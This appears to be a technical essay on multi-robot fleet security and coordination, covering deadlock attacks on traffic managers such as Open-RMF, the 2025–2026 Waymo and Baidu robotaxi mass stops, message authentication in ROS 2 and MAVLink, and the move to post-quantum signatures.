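Open-RMF, an open-source system, connects the managers themselves. According to the *RMF Core Overview* from the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), each manager reports its robots' expected routes to a shared schedule. If two routes conflict, the managers propose alternatives, and a separate program called a judge chooses among them. The current judge treats all robots as equal and picks the solution with the least total delay, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the example, the judge's rule would replace both vendors' rules.

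This only works if the managers cooperate. In any one space, Open-RMF accepts at most one fleet that reports its movements but takes no instructions, because two such fleets could not make way for each other. OSRF warns that a fleet with no connection to Open-RMF will probably cause deadlocks.

Some conflicts remain even between cooperating fleets. In the forum thread *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots headed to the same* (2022), a developer wrote that the system was not expected to succeed when several robots want the same destination at once. *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* (Chakravarty) describes a later addition that lets robots reserve chargers, parking spots and other shared resources.

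OSRF's *Navigation Graph Strategies* describes how Open-RMF can lock a narrow area so that it admits one robot at a time, first come, first served. Robots then cannot deadlock inside the area, but every robot waiting outside depends on the one inside to leave and release the lock.

### An attacker at the crossing

Suppose now that the westbound robot is compromised and parks in the north-east square. The northbound robot waits for it, the eastbound robot waits for the northbound one, and the southbound robot waits for the eastbound one. The parked robot waits for nobody, so the wait-for graph is a chain without a cycle:

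$$\text{southbound} \to \text{eastbound} \to \text{northbound} \to \text{westbound}$$

Detection that looks only for cycles therefore finds nothing. The limit of three robots fails too, because it assumes that a robot with a free square ahead will drive on. The manager can notice the long wait and order the parked robot to reverse, but a compromised robot can ignore the order. Moving the honest robots away works only if they have another route.

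An attacker may also be able to stop an honest robot in the middle of a crossing by blocking the message that renews its permission to be there. Under the VDA interface, a robot can need permission to enter a zone, and that permission can expire. If it expires while the robot is inside, the robot stops there unless the zone's settings specify otherwise.

A robot that reserves space and never uses it defeats avoidance. Suppose a lock admits one robot at a time, each robot takes 5 seconds to cross, and a reservation lasts up to 30 seconds. With a steady queue, 12 robots cross per minute. Suppose an attacker then keeps joining the queue, which always contains four honest robots. The four take 20 seconds to cross, and the attacker's unused reservation then leaves the space empty for 30 seconds, so only 4.8 robots cross per minute. If the attacker reserves under four invented names (a Sybil attack),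 the rate falls to 1.7 per minute. Honest robots still get through, so this is not a deadlock, and a search for cycles will not find it.

An attacker can also target the shared table of Yamauchi and colleagues. Only one robot can use it at a time, so a robot that never gives up its turn stops all the others from planning.

An attacker can also drive through the crossing normally and withhold the message that it has left. An Action Dependency Graph then keeps every later robot waiting, because the manager never receives that message. A robot that leaves no marker would have a similar effect on the marker protocol of Fioravantes and colleagues. Under the VDA interface, the manager cannot solve the problem by cancelling the robot's permission, because it must treat the permission as valid until the robot confirms the cancellation. This rule protects against collisions with a robot that never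 received the cancellation, but it also lets a silent robot keep the crossing closed.

Open-RMF handles robots without a task differently. A user reported in *Mutex group is released when robot is not performing task* (cwrx777, 2024) that the system takes away a robot's lock about 10 seconds after its task ends, even if the robot is still standing in the locked area. A developer replied that the software cannot predict when, if ever, a robot without a task will move, and that a permanent lock would probably be an error. Another user objected that the next robot may then drive up to an obstacle the system does not account for. Open-RMF lets a robot with a task keep its lock, so an attacker can avoid the forced release by keeping a task open.

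Each design suits the failure it addresses. A camera above the crossing would help with both, because the manager could confirm that the floor is empty before sending the next robot.

False position reports can defeat deadlock detection and recovery. If a compromised robot stands in the crossing but reports that it has left, the manager sends another robot in. The second robot's sensors stop it in time, but the manager's wait-for graph has no arrow showing why it is waiting. The attacker can also report positions that create a false cycle in the graph. The manager then keeps ordering honest robots to reverse, so its recovery method puts the fleet in a livelock.

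Some reservation systems for road intersections depend on similar reports. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes how a car can reserve the intersection while stuck behind another car that needs the same space. The front car has no reservation, and the rear car can't get past it. To filter out such requests, the system estimates each car's distance from its reported arrival speed $v_a$, its reported arrival time $t_a$ and the current time $t$:

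$$d = v_a\,(t_a - t)$$

The paper assumes that drivers have no incentive to misreport these values, but an attacker does. Suppose the front car is 40 metres from the intersection and the attacker is behind it, at 50 metres. If the attacker reports a speed of 10 m/s and an arrival in 3 seconds, the system calculates a distance of 30 metres and treats the attacker as the car in front. If the attacker always sends its request first, the deadlock continues.

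An attacker can block another robot without sending a false message. When the honest robot on the open floor turns left to get around the attacker, the attacker can move the same way and stay between the robot and its goal. Random pushes and rotated goals break up an accidental deadlock, but an attacker can keep recreating the deadlock. *LiveNet* (2024) notes more generally that right-of-way, reservation and auction rules often falter when other robots may not cooperate.

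### Safe robots that never finish

Engineers distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (the robots eventually do their jobs). A robot can usually stay safe by stopping, whatever the others do, but to finish a job it needs them to get out of its way, so a fleet can avoid every collision and still never complete a task. A stopped robot is also an obstacle, as the robotaxi standstills in San Francisco and Wuhan showed.

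Deadlocks and collisions are often prevented by separate systems. In the forum thread *How to avoid robots collision and deadlock?*, a developer explains that Open-RMF is meant to eliminate deadlocks, and that robots still need safety systems in their own hardware. If an attacker deceives only the traffic software, those safety systems still prevent collisions, but the robots remain stuck.

If a parked robot blocks the only route, no traffic software can guarantee that every job gets done. A layout can withstand any F parked robots only if the remaining points stay connected whichever F points the robots block. An open rectangular grid meets this condition for F = 1, but two parked robots can seal off a corner. If a robot parks in a layout's only doorway, somebody has to remove it.

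Experiments are missing on robots that park on purpose, reserve space they do not need, withhold release messages or lie about their position. The two studies led by Zahrádka tested accidental delays, and Zhu and colleagues tested ordinary congestion. Fioravantes and colleagues consider an adversary that chooses which robots are late, but only in proofs, and the delayed robots otherwise follow the protocol. These results therefore cannot show how much work a real warehouse would lose to one malicious robot, or how much it would help to detect robots that leave their planned paths.

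## How a whole fleet stops at once

A fault in something every robot depends on, such as a server, a software version or a rule about when to stop, can stop the whole fleet at once, wherever the robots are. This is called correlated failure, because many machines fail together from a shared cause. A robot parked in a doorway, by contrast, holds up only the robots that need that doorway.

Suppose each of 1,000 robots is out of action 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, one robot is down on average, and the chance of finding ten or more down at once is about one in ten million. If instead they stop only when a shared server is down, and that happens 0.1% of the time, an average of one robot is still down, but all 1,000 stop together for about nine hours a year.

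Shared causes of failure also weaken guarantees that hold only for up to F Byzantine robots. If the whole fleet runs the same software, an attacker who finds one exploitable flaw may be able to take over every robot.

Two robotaxi fleets stopped partly or completely within four months of each other. Nobody has publicly attributed either case to an attack, but an attacker could cause much the same result by disrupting a service that the cars share.

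### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, so some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

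Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

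People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic.

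Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this view. The cars followed their rule, but the company had not yet adapted the confirmation checks from its early deployment to a much larger fleet.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed from pictures taken that day that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith points out that staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

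Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, Waymo described a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

The alert and the marking apply only to power cuts, and the fleet has since caused jams for other reasons. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco around the Fourth of July 2026. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

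### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates, but invented numbers show how quickly a backlog can build up. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number of new requests to 150 a minute. After $t$ minutes,

$$\text{requests waiting} = (150-100)\,t$$

$$\text{wait for a new request} = \frac{(150-100)\,t}{100} \text{ minutes}$$

After 30 minutes, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Even if new requests then fall to 80 a minute, staff can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so they need another 75 minutes to clear it.

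Early action therefore matters. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. At the invented rates, 2,750 requests would be waiting by then, and a new request would take 27.5 minutes. An alert after five minutes would come when only 250 were waiting.

Repeated requests can make the backlog much worse. Suppose each car asks a second time if it gets no answer within five minutes, and staff take as long to handle the repeat as the original. The repeats begin in the fifteenth minute and double the number of incoming requests to 300 a minute. After 30 minutes, 3,750 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 37.5 minutes. Software that recognises and discards duplicates would prevent this extra backlog.

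An attacker only needs to exceed the staff's spare capacity. If the usual load is 80 requests a minute and staff can answer 100, more than 20 extra requests a minute will make the queue grow for as long as the attack lasts. Authentication can filter out requests from cars that don't exist, but it doesn't help if the attacker confuses real cars, for example by covering traffic lights, because their requests are genuine.

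### Wuhan, March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said they were still investigating. Their statement mentioned numerous cars, but the figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

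The cars stopped in the middle of main roads and elevated expressways, and other vehicles ran into some of them, though police reported no injuries. TechNode reported that emergency buttons in the cars failed and that the customer service lines were busy. When a whole fleet stops at once, all its passengers call the same lines. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. About half an hour after his car stopped on an elevated road, an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause.

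Later explanations were more specific than the police statement. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Apollo Go's central servers than had their driving software fail. Analysts quoted by TechNode suggested that trouble with cloud communication, or a flaw in the software, had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their connection but gives no evidence. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but so would a faulty update or a false stop command from a server.

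The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. Five months later, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the stop or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No official finding on the cause appears to have come out since. Service resumed in some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. The company's notice to users that month listed network failure and hacking among the known risks, but this is not evidence that either caused the March stop.

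National regulators responded to the stop in April, well before any finding, by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without needing a human to intervene, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three agencies also met officials from cities with robotaxis and called for safety reviews. During the suspension, companies could not add cars to their fleets or expand to new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Licensing resumed gradually in some cities after the reviews ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). All three reports rely on unnamed sources.

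China also released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving in August, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk strategy, meaning what the car does when it can't safely continue its trip (Chi, 2026, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*). According to the ifeng commentary, a June draft required cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves. The industry ministry had started work on the standard in 2025, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so it was not simply a response to Wuhan.

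### What the remedies cost

Stopping when in doubt is usually a sensible rule for one car, but when hundreds of cars stop together, much of the burden falls on other people. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that San Francisco's emergency management chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Every remedy for mass stops has its own risks.

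One option is to let cars proceed on their own judgement. In the queue example, the backlog stops growing if the cars settle at least a third of the cases without asking the staff, but then nobody checks those decisions. If a car misjudged one dark signal in 1,000, a day with 7,000 crossings would produce about seven errors, and cars with the same software would tend to make the same mistakes. If cars go ahead whenever they can't reach the staff, an attacker could also remove the human check by jamming the radio link. A false blackout marking might have a similar effect by making cars ask less often.

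Cars could also pull over before they stop, which would keep the traffic lanes open. Zhu thinks the cars in Wuhan should ideally have done this. The passenger's car on the elevated road did leave the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so at least that car could still drive. Smith says a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3, a lower grade of automation.

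But to pull over, a car has to keep driving after something has gone wrong. This is reasonable if the car has only lost its connection, but dangerous if its cameras or driving software have failed. Some elevated roads have no shoulder, and 100 cars looking for kerb space at once could block the side streets instead.

Staggered retries solve a narrower problem. Suppose a server comes back after an outage and crashes again because 1,000 cars contact it in the same second. If each car first waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the server receives only about 100 requests a minute. This doesn't help the remote staff, who at 100 answers a minute need about ten minutes for all 1,000 requests either way. Random delays can also hold back an urgent request, such as one from a car blocking an ambulance. The operator could let urgent requests skip the delay, but an attacker could then mark every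 request as urgent.

Separate failure zones limit how many robots one fault can stop. If an operator divides 1,000 cars evenly among five independent servers, losing one server stops 200 cars. Installing new software in one zone at a time also limits the damage from a bad update, but the last zones to be updated keep the old version's known flaws for longer.

Dividing the remote staff among the zones can leave one team overloaded while the others have spare capacity. Suppose each of five teams can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 10. If a power cut raises the number in one zone to 50, the local team falls behind by 30 requests every minute, even though the five teams together could handle the total of 90. Sharing the staff across zones avoids this, but a large enough surge in one zone will then delay answers in all of them.

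Zones also must not share anything whose failure or theft would stop them all. If one set of stolen cloud credentials works for all five servers, an attacker can still stop the whole fleet. Zones can also depend on the same physical infrastructure. The power cut in San Francisco hit the traffic lights and Waymo's own facilities and knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Splitting the fleet across five servers would not have helped cars that had no signal to reach any of them.

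## What authenticated messages prove

Many of the attacks described so far begin with a message that the receiving robot should have rejected. Authentication lets a robot reject messages from outsiders and messages that somebody altered in transit.

### One position message, check by check

Suppose drone 7, one of a fleet of ten, broadcasts "drone 7, message 41, 10:00:00, 12 metres east, 30 metres north". Drone 8 receives the message and has to decide whether to rely on it when steering.

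Most radio protocols add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so the receiver can detect bits flipped by noise. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, because anyone can compute it. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, point out that an attacker who alters a drone's packets in transit can keep their checksums valid.

A message authentication code also depends on a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the message $m$ and the key $K$ and attaches it:

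$$t = \text{MAC}_K(m)$$

Drone 8 holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. A match proves that someone who holds $K$ computed the tag for exactly these bytes.

If only drones 7 and 8 hold $K$, and drone 8 did not write the message, then drone 7 did. But if all ten drones share $K$, a compromised drone 3 can write "drone 7, message 41, 10:00:00, 50 metres east, 30 metres north" and compute the tag for it. The tag depends only on the message and the key, so it matches the one drone 7 would have computed, and drone 8 cannot tell who sent it. One captured drone can then impersonate any other drone in the fleet. A separate key for each pair of drones prevents this, but ten drones need 45 keys and a thousand need 499,500, and every broadcast has to carry a separate tag for each receiver.

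With public-key signatures, each drone signs with a private key that it never shares. Others can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to sign. A valid signature proves that someone with drone 7's private key signed exactly these bytes. Drone 8 also has to know that the public key belongs to drone 7, so it relies on a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement that the key is drone 7's. Public-key signatures take more computing and make messages longer. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while some drones use tags of only 6 bytes.

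An attacker can still record message 41 and replay it an hour later with its valid signature. To prevent this, drone 8 can remember the highest message number it has accepted from drone 7 and reject any message whose number is not higher. This proves that a message is new to drone 8, but not that it is recent. If an attacker jams drone 8's receiver, records message 41 elsewhere and delivers it 20 seconds later, the message will pass the check unless a later one has already got through. A timestamp lets drone 8 reject old messages, provided that the drones' clocks agree. If drone 8 accepts messages up to one second old, a drone flying at 10 m/s may be 10 metres from its reported position, and if the limit is one minute, it may be 600 metres away.

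Encrypting a robot's position hides it from outsiders but does not by itself prove who sent it. With some ciphers, an attacker who cannot read the position can still change it, because flipping a bit in the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted one. Modern methods therefore combine encryption with an authentication code.

Suppose an attacker deceives drone 7's satellite receiver, so that the drone calculates its position as 22 metres east instead of 12. The drone signs the false position, adds the correct number and time, and encrypts the message. Every check passes, because the checks cover only the sender, the bytes and the time, all of which are genuine. The checks also pass if an attacker controls drone 7's software and enters 22 as the position.

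Commands have the same problem. SMACCMPilot, an autopilot from a US military research programme, accepts only authenticated commands that follow the protocol's format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that these checks do not protect the drone if the protocol allows a correctly formatted command that harms it.

### Two signed reports that contradict each other

Signatures can expose one kind of lie, equivocation. In the averaging example, a Byzantine robot reported 0 to two robots and 100 to two others. Suppose it has to sign each report along with the round number. If a robot from one pair compares reports with a robot from the other, they will find two different values signed by the same sender for the same round. An honest robot signs only one value per round, so the two reports are evidence of equivocation that any other robot can check without trusting the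 robots that found it.

This works only with public-key signatures. With a shared group key, either accuser could have computed the second tag itself. Without the round number, the sender could claim that its value had changed between the two reports. The robots must also be in contact to discover the contradiction. To save bandwidth, they can first compare hashes (short fingerprints of the reports) and exchange the full reports only if the hashes differ.

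An honest robot can look guilty of sending conflicting values if a thief uses its private key to sign a second value, or if it loses its round counter in a restart and reuses a round number. Saving the counter before each transmission prevents such reuse. If a Byzantine robot sends every other robot the same signed value, such as 100, there is no contradiction to find, even if the value is false. Protocols for exact agreement can still use signatures to tolerate more Byzantine robots than they could without them.

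### Certificates and permissions in ROS 2

ROS 2 is a widely used software framework in which a robot's programs publish data, such as its position, on named topics that other programs subscribe to. ROS 2 usually sends the data through a messaging standard called DDS. The DDS Security specification adds five plugins, which *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists as authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. SROS2 is a set of tools for creating the keys and files that the plugins need. Its developers built it because security in ROS 2 was still hard to use, according to *SROS2* (2022).

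The operator gives each program a private key, an identity certificate and a permission file that lists the topics it may publish or read. An authority signs the permission file, so a program cannot extend its own rights. When two programs discover each other, they carry out a handshake of three messages:

1. The first program sends its certificate, its permission file, a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange.
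2. The second checks the certificate and replies with the same four items of its own, plus a signature that covers both programs' random numbers and key halves.
3. The first checks that signature and returns one of its own.

The signatures prove that each program holds the private key for its certificate, and the random numbers prevent an attacker from replaying an old handshake. Both programs then compute the same secret from the two halves and use it to exchange the keys that protect their data. Later messages need only fast authentication codes made with shared keys, and encryption is optional.

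These later messages can have the weakness of a group key. A publisher normally gives all subscribers to a topic the same key, so that it needs to protect each message only once. A compromised subscriber can then forge the publisher's messages to the other subscribers. The specification's optional origin authentication guards against this by adding a separate code for each subscriber, which makes messages longer. Even with this option, robots cannot use the messages to prove equivocation to a third robot, because the codes are not public-key signatures, despite the setting's name, "SIGN".

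ROS 2 runs without any of these protections until the operator turns them on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites the security company Alias Robotics, which counted more than 640 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone could reach from the internet.

Even with security turned on, a program can keep access it should no longer have. The same survey describes work by Deng and colleagues (2022), who found three design flaws in SROS2 that allow this. Withdrawing access is difficult in any such system because the signature on an old permission file stays valid after the operator issues a stricter one. Permissions can also be too broad from the start.

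An attacker can also steal the keys. The survey cites a demonstration in which a tampered copy of the SROS2 tools leaked keys while creating them, by hiding them in ordinary-looking internet address lookups. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, attacked a robot's computer by spying on its encryption library and changing a security configuration file. DDS Security assumes that the operating system is secure and does not keep checking that it is.

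The effect of this protection on performance is poorly documented for current versions of ROS 2. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) measured delay and throughput on wired and wireless networks and found that the built-in security performed worse than a VPN, an encrypted tunnel between machines. It also found that the default DDS software did not conform to the security specification. Both results concern early versions. A VPN alone is a weaker defence because it does not control which programs may publish on which topics.

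*Securing Swarms* (2025) recommended adding intrusion detection, because SROS2 alone does not make a ROS 2 system secure. Researchers have few recorded attacks on ROS systems to train such detectors on.

### One shared key for a drone fleet

The two main open-source autopilots for drones, PX4 and ArduPilot, exchange commands and telemetry through a protocol called MAVLink. Its first version had no authentication. The second has optional "message signing", which is really a shared-key code. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines it as

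$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} \,\|\, \text{message} \,\|\, \text{link ID} \,\|\, \text{timestamp})$$

where $\|$ joins the parts end to end and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message: 1 for the link ID, 6 for the timestamp and 6 for the signature. An attacker who guessed signatures at 1,000 a second would need thousands of years to hit a valid one.

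The timestamp counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message from the same sender on the same link. A receiver discards a message if its timestamp is older than the previous message's or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock.

The common MAVLink libraries support only one key per link, although the protocol allows more. If a whole swarm uses the same key, any compromised drone or ground station can sign messages as any other.

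A restart can weaken the protection against replay. According to one version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves its timestamp when it receives a key and when it shuts down properly. But most people switch off a drone by pulling out the battery, so the saved timestamp usually dates from the day the key was loaded. Suppose an operator loads a key on 1 May, an attacker records a signed landing command on 10 May, and the drone restarts on 20 May. Until the drone learns the correct time or receives a newer message from the same sender, it treats the recorded command as new. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute, which would nearly remove this weakness.

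The bigger problem is that many drones may not use signing at all, because PX4 leaves it off until someone loads a key. In March 2026, this default was entered in the public register of software vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), anyone who can reach an unsigned MAVLink link can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) listed no known exploitation at the time.

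PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that even with signing on, the autopilot accepts unsigned radio status reports and heartbeats on every link. Heartbeats show that a system is still connected, so an attacker who forges the ground station's heartbeats might keep a drone from noticing that it has lost contact. The guide also says that operators have to replace keys by hand and that nobody has audited PX4's implementation. In ArduPilot, anyone with access to the USB port can turn signing off, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*.

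The 13 bytes matter on a slow radio. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) gives data rates of 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second for typical drone telemetry radios. If a position message takes 40 bytes without a signature and 53 with one, the slowest of these radios can send 60 unsigned messages per second but only 45 signed ones.

### Delay, silence and harmful commands

Cryptography can check only the messages that arrive, so it stops neither jamming nor deliberate delay.

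Sonaglio and colleagues showed that a small amount of traffic can disturb a drone controlled over 5G. Their attacker was another subscriber on the same part of the network and did not break authentication or alter any commands. On a commercial Nokia system, a stream of 25 small packets per second caused the loss of 12 of 210 commands, and short bursts bounced off another device caused the loss of 34 of 209. On a software test network, the loss reached 19.8%.

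The connection looked healthy throughout, with at most 2.8% of ordinary network probes lost. In the first attack, half of the probes returned within 25 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 600 milliseconds. An operator who monitors only whether the drone is connected would miss these delays.

The study also covers an attacker who controls a base station, where 5G's radio encryption ends, and rewrites commands there. MAVLink signing protects against this rewriting because the base station does not have the key, but signing cannot make a delayed command arrive on time.

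A compromised robot can also stay silent towards some of its neighbours while sending correct, signed reports to the rest. If drone 8 receives messages 41 and 43 from drone 7, it can detect that 42 is missing but can't determine whether the radio lost it or drone 7 withheld it. This silence leaves no evidence, unlike equivocation, which leaves two conflicting signed messages.

A compromised ground station can send harmful commands with valid signatures. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) gives the example of a station controlled by a disgruntled employee. The paper describes a large part of MAVLink as formal rules and generates software that checks each message against them during flight. This software can block commands that break the rules, but not harmful commands that follow them. Deceived sensors are even harder to defend against,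 because even a trusted chip that certifies a reading cannot verify that the satellite signal behind it was real.

### The warning of 2 December 2026

All these checks assume that an attacker cannot forge a signature or work out a key. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

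Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the warning referred to weaknesses their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so a fleet operator cannot tell from the public statements which robots are affected, if any.

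The agencies and the companies both recommend a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break today's common public-key signatures. The joint statement says the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, because those rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) also says it remains confident in them.

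Matishak and Martin report that US federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by 2031 and finish the whole transition by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Neither timetable binds a private robot fleet, but a robot bought today may still be working in 2035.

### New signatures for old robots

For long-lived robots, the signature on the software matters most. Many robots check each software update with a public key stored in a chip. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install hostile software on every robot of that model and then use the robots' own keys. NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms in such chips may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so buyers should ask for post-quantum protection from the start, or they may have to replace the hardware.

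Protecting position signatures against future attacks is less urgent than protecting encrypted messages. An attacker who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them in ten years, but a position signature forged in ten years cannot affect how a robot moves today. Signatures kept as evidence of equivocation have to stay secure for longer.

Signature size is the main difficulty on small radios. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes. That is negligible next to a software update of many megabytes, but it is about 60 times the size of a 40-byte position message. The table shows how long a drone radio takes to send the added bytes alone.

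| Addition to each message | Bytes | Time at 19.2 kbit/s | Time at 250 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVLink signing | 13 | 5 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 | 27 ms | 2 ms |
| Shortest ML-DSA signature | 2,420 | 1,008 ms | 77 ms |

On the slowest radio, a drone could send less than one signed position per second. A long signature is also easier to lose. If each packet holds 255 bytes, the signature needs ten packets. If the radio loses 5% of packets, all ten arrive only 60% of the time.

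A fleet can avoid most of this overhead by using post-quantum signatures only in the handshake and short shared-key codes afterwards. Quantum computers threaten these codes much less than they threaten today's public-key signatures. To keep evidence of equivocation, each robot could also sign one hash of all its messages every minute, which would use 1.7% of the slowest radio's capacity. The other robots would then get the evidence up to a minute late.

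The NSA's urgency surprised Bruce Schneier, a security expert. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) cautions that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics ML-DSA relies on. Sabin reports that the attack needs more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical, and that it is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. But Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

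This is a good reason to buy robots that can change algorithms more than once, and the NSA asks for spare memory and processing power for that purpose. A robot can also attach both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature, so that an attacker has to break both. If the robot already sends an ML-DSA signature, adding the elliptic-curve one increases the total signature length by less than 3%.

Both measures fail if the other robots still accept an old signature on its own. An operator may want to allow this when some robots cannot be updated, but an attacker who can forge old signatures could then pose as one of those robots. The operator can instead connect the old robots through a gateway that checks their messages and signs them again. The attacker could still forge messages on the link between an old robot and the gateway, and the rest of the fleet has to trust the gateway.

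## Robot identities, permissions and decentralised identifiers

A valid signature shows which private key signed a message. The receiver also has to know which robot holds that key and what that robot may do. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in three makes of robot that let someone with access to one robot, or with only an ordinary user account, reach other robots. In each case, a server correctly identified the user or robot but did not check their permissions.

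### From the factory to the second owner

In most fleets, a server called a certificate authority confirms each robot's identity by signing its certificate. The operator or manufacturer usually controls this server.

Suppose an operator buys a robot that will become robot 12 in its fleet. At enrolment, the robot generates a key pair and sends the authority its public key in a signed request. The signature shows that the sender holds the private key, but any laptop could send the same kind of request and call itself robot 12. Many manufacturers therefore install a first certificate in the factory. The authority checks this certificate against the serial numbers of the robots the operator bought, then issues the robot a fleet certificate. If the authority skips this check and accepts any device that connects during setup, an attacker can enrol a robot that doesn't exist.

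Robot 12 then has to store its private key. If the key is an ordinary file, anyone who breaks into the robot can copy it and use it from anywhere, even after the operator has cleaned the robot's software. A secure chip can sign messages without releasing the key. An attacker who controls the robot's software can still use the chip to sign false messages, but loses that ability when the operator regains control.

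The certificate gives the robot's name, and separate rules set its permissions. Robot 12, for example, should be able only to read its own orders and publish its own state. A careless administrator may write one rule that lets every robot read and publish on every channel. This mistake is easy to miss because all the robots still work normally. It shows up only if somebody logs in as robot 12 and tries to read robot 13's messages or send it commands.

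Robot 12 has to renew its certificate before it expires. It generates a new key pair and signs the renewal request with the old key. A thief who has copied the old key can do the same, so the certificate authority should raise an alarm if it receives two renewal requests for the same certificate.

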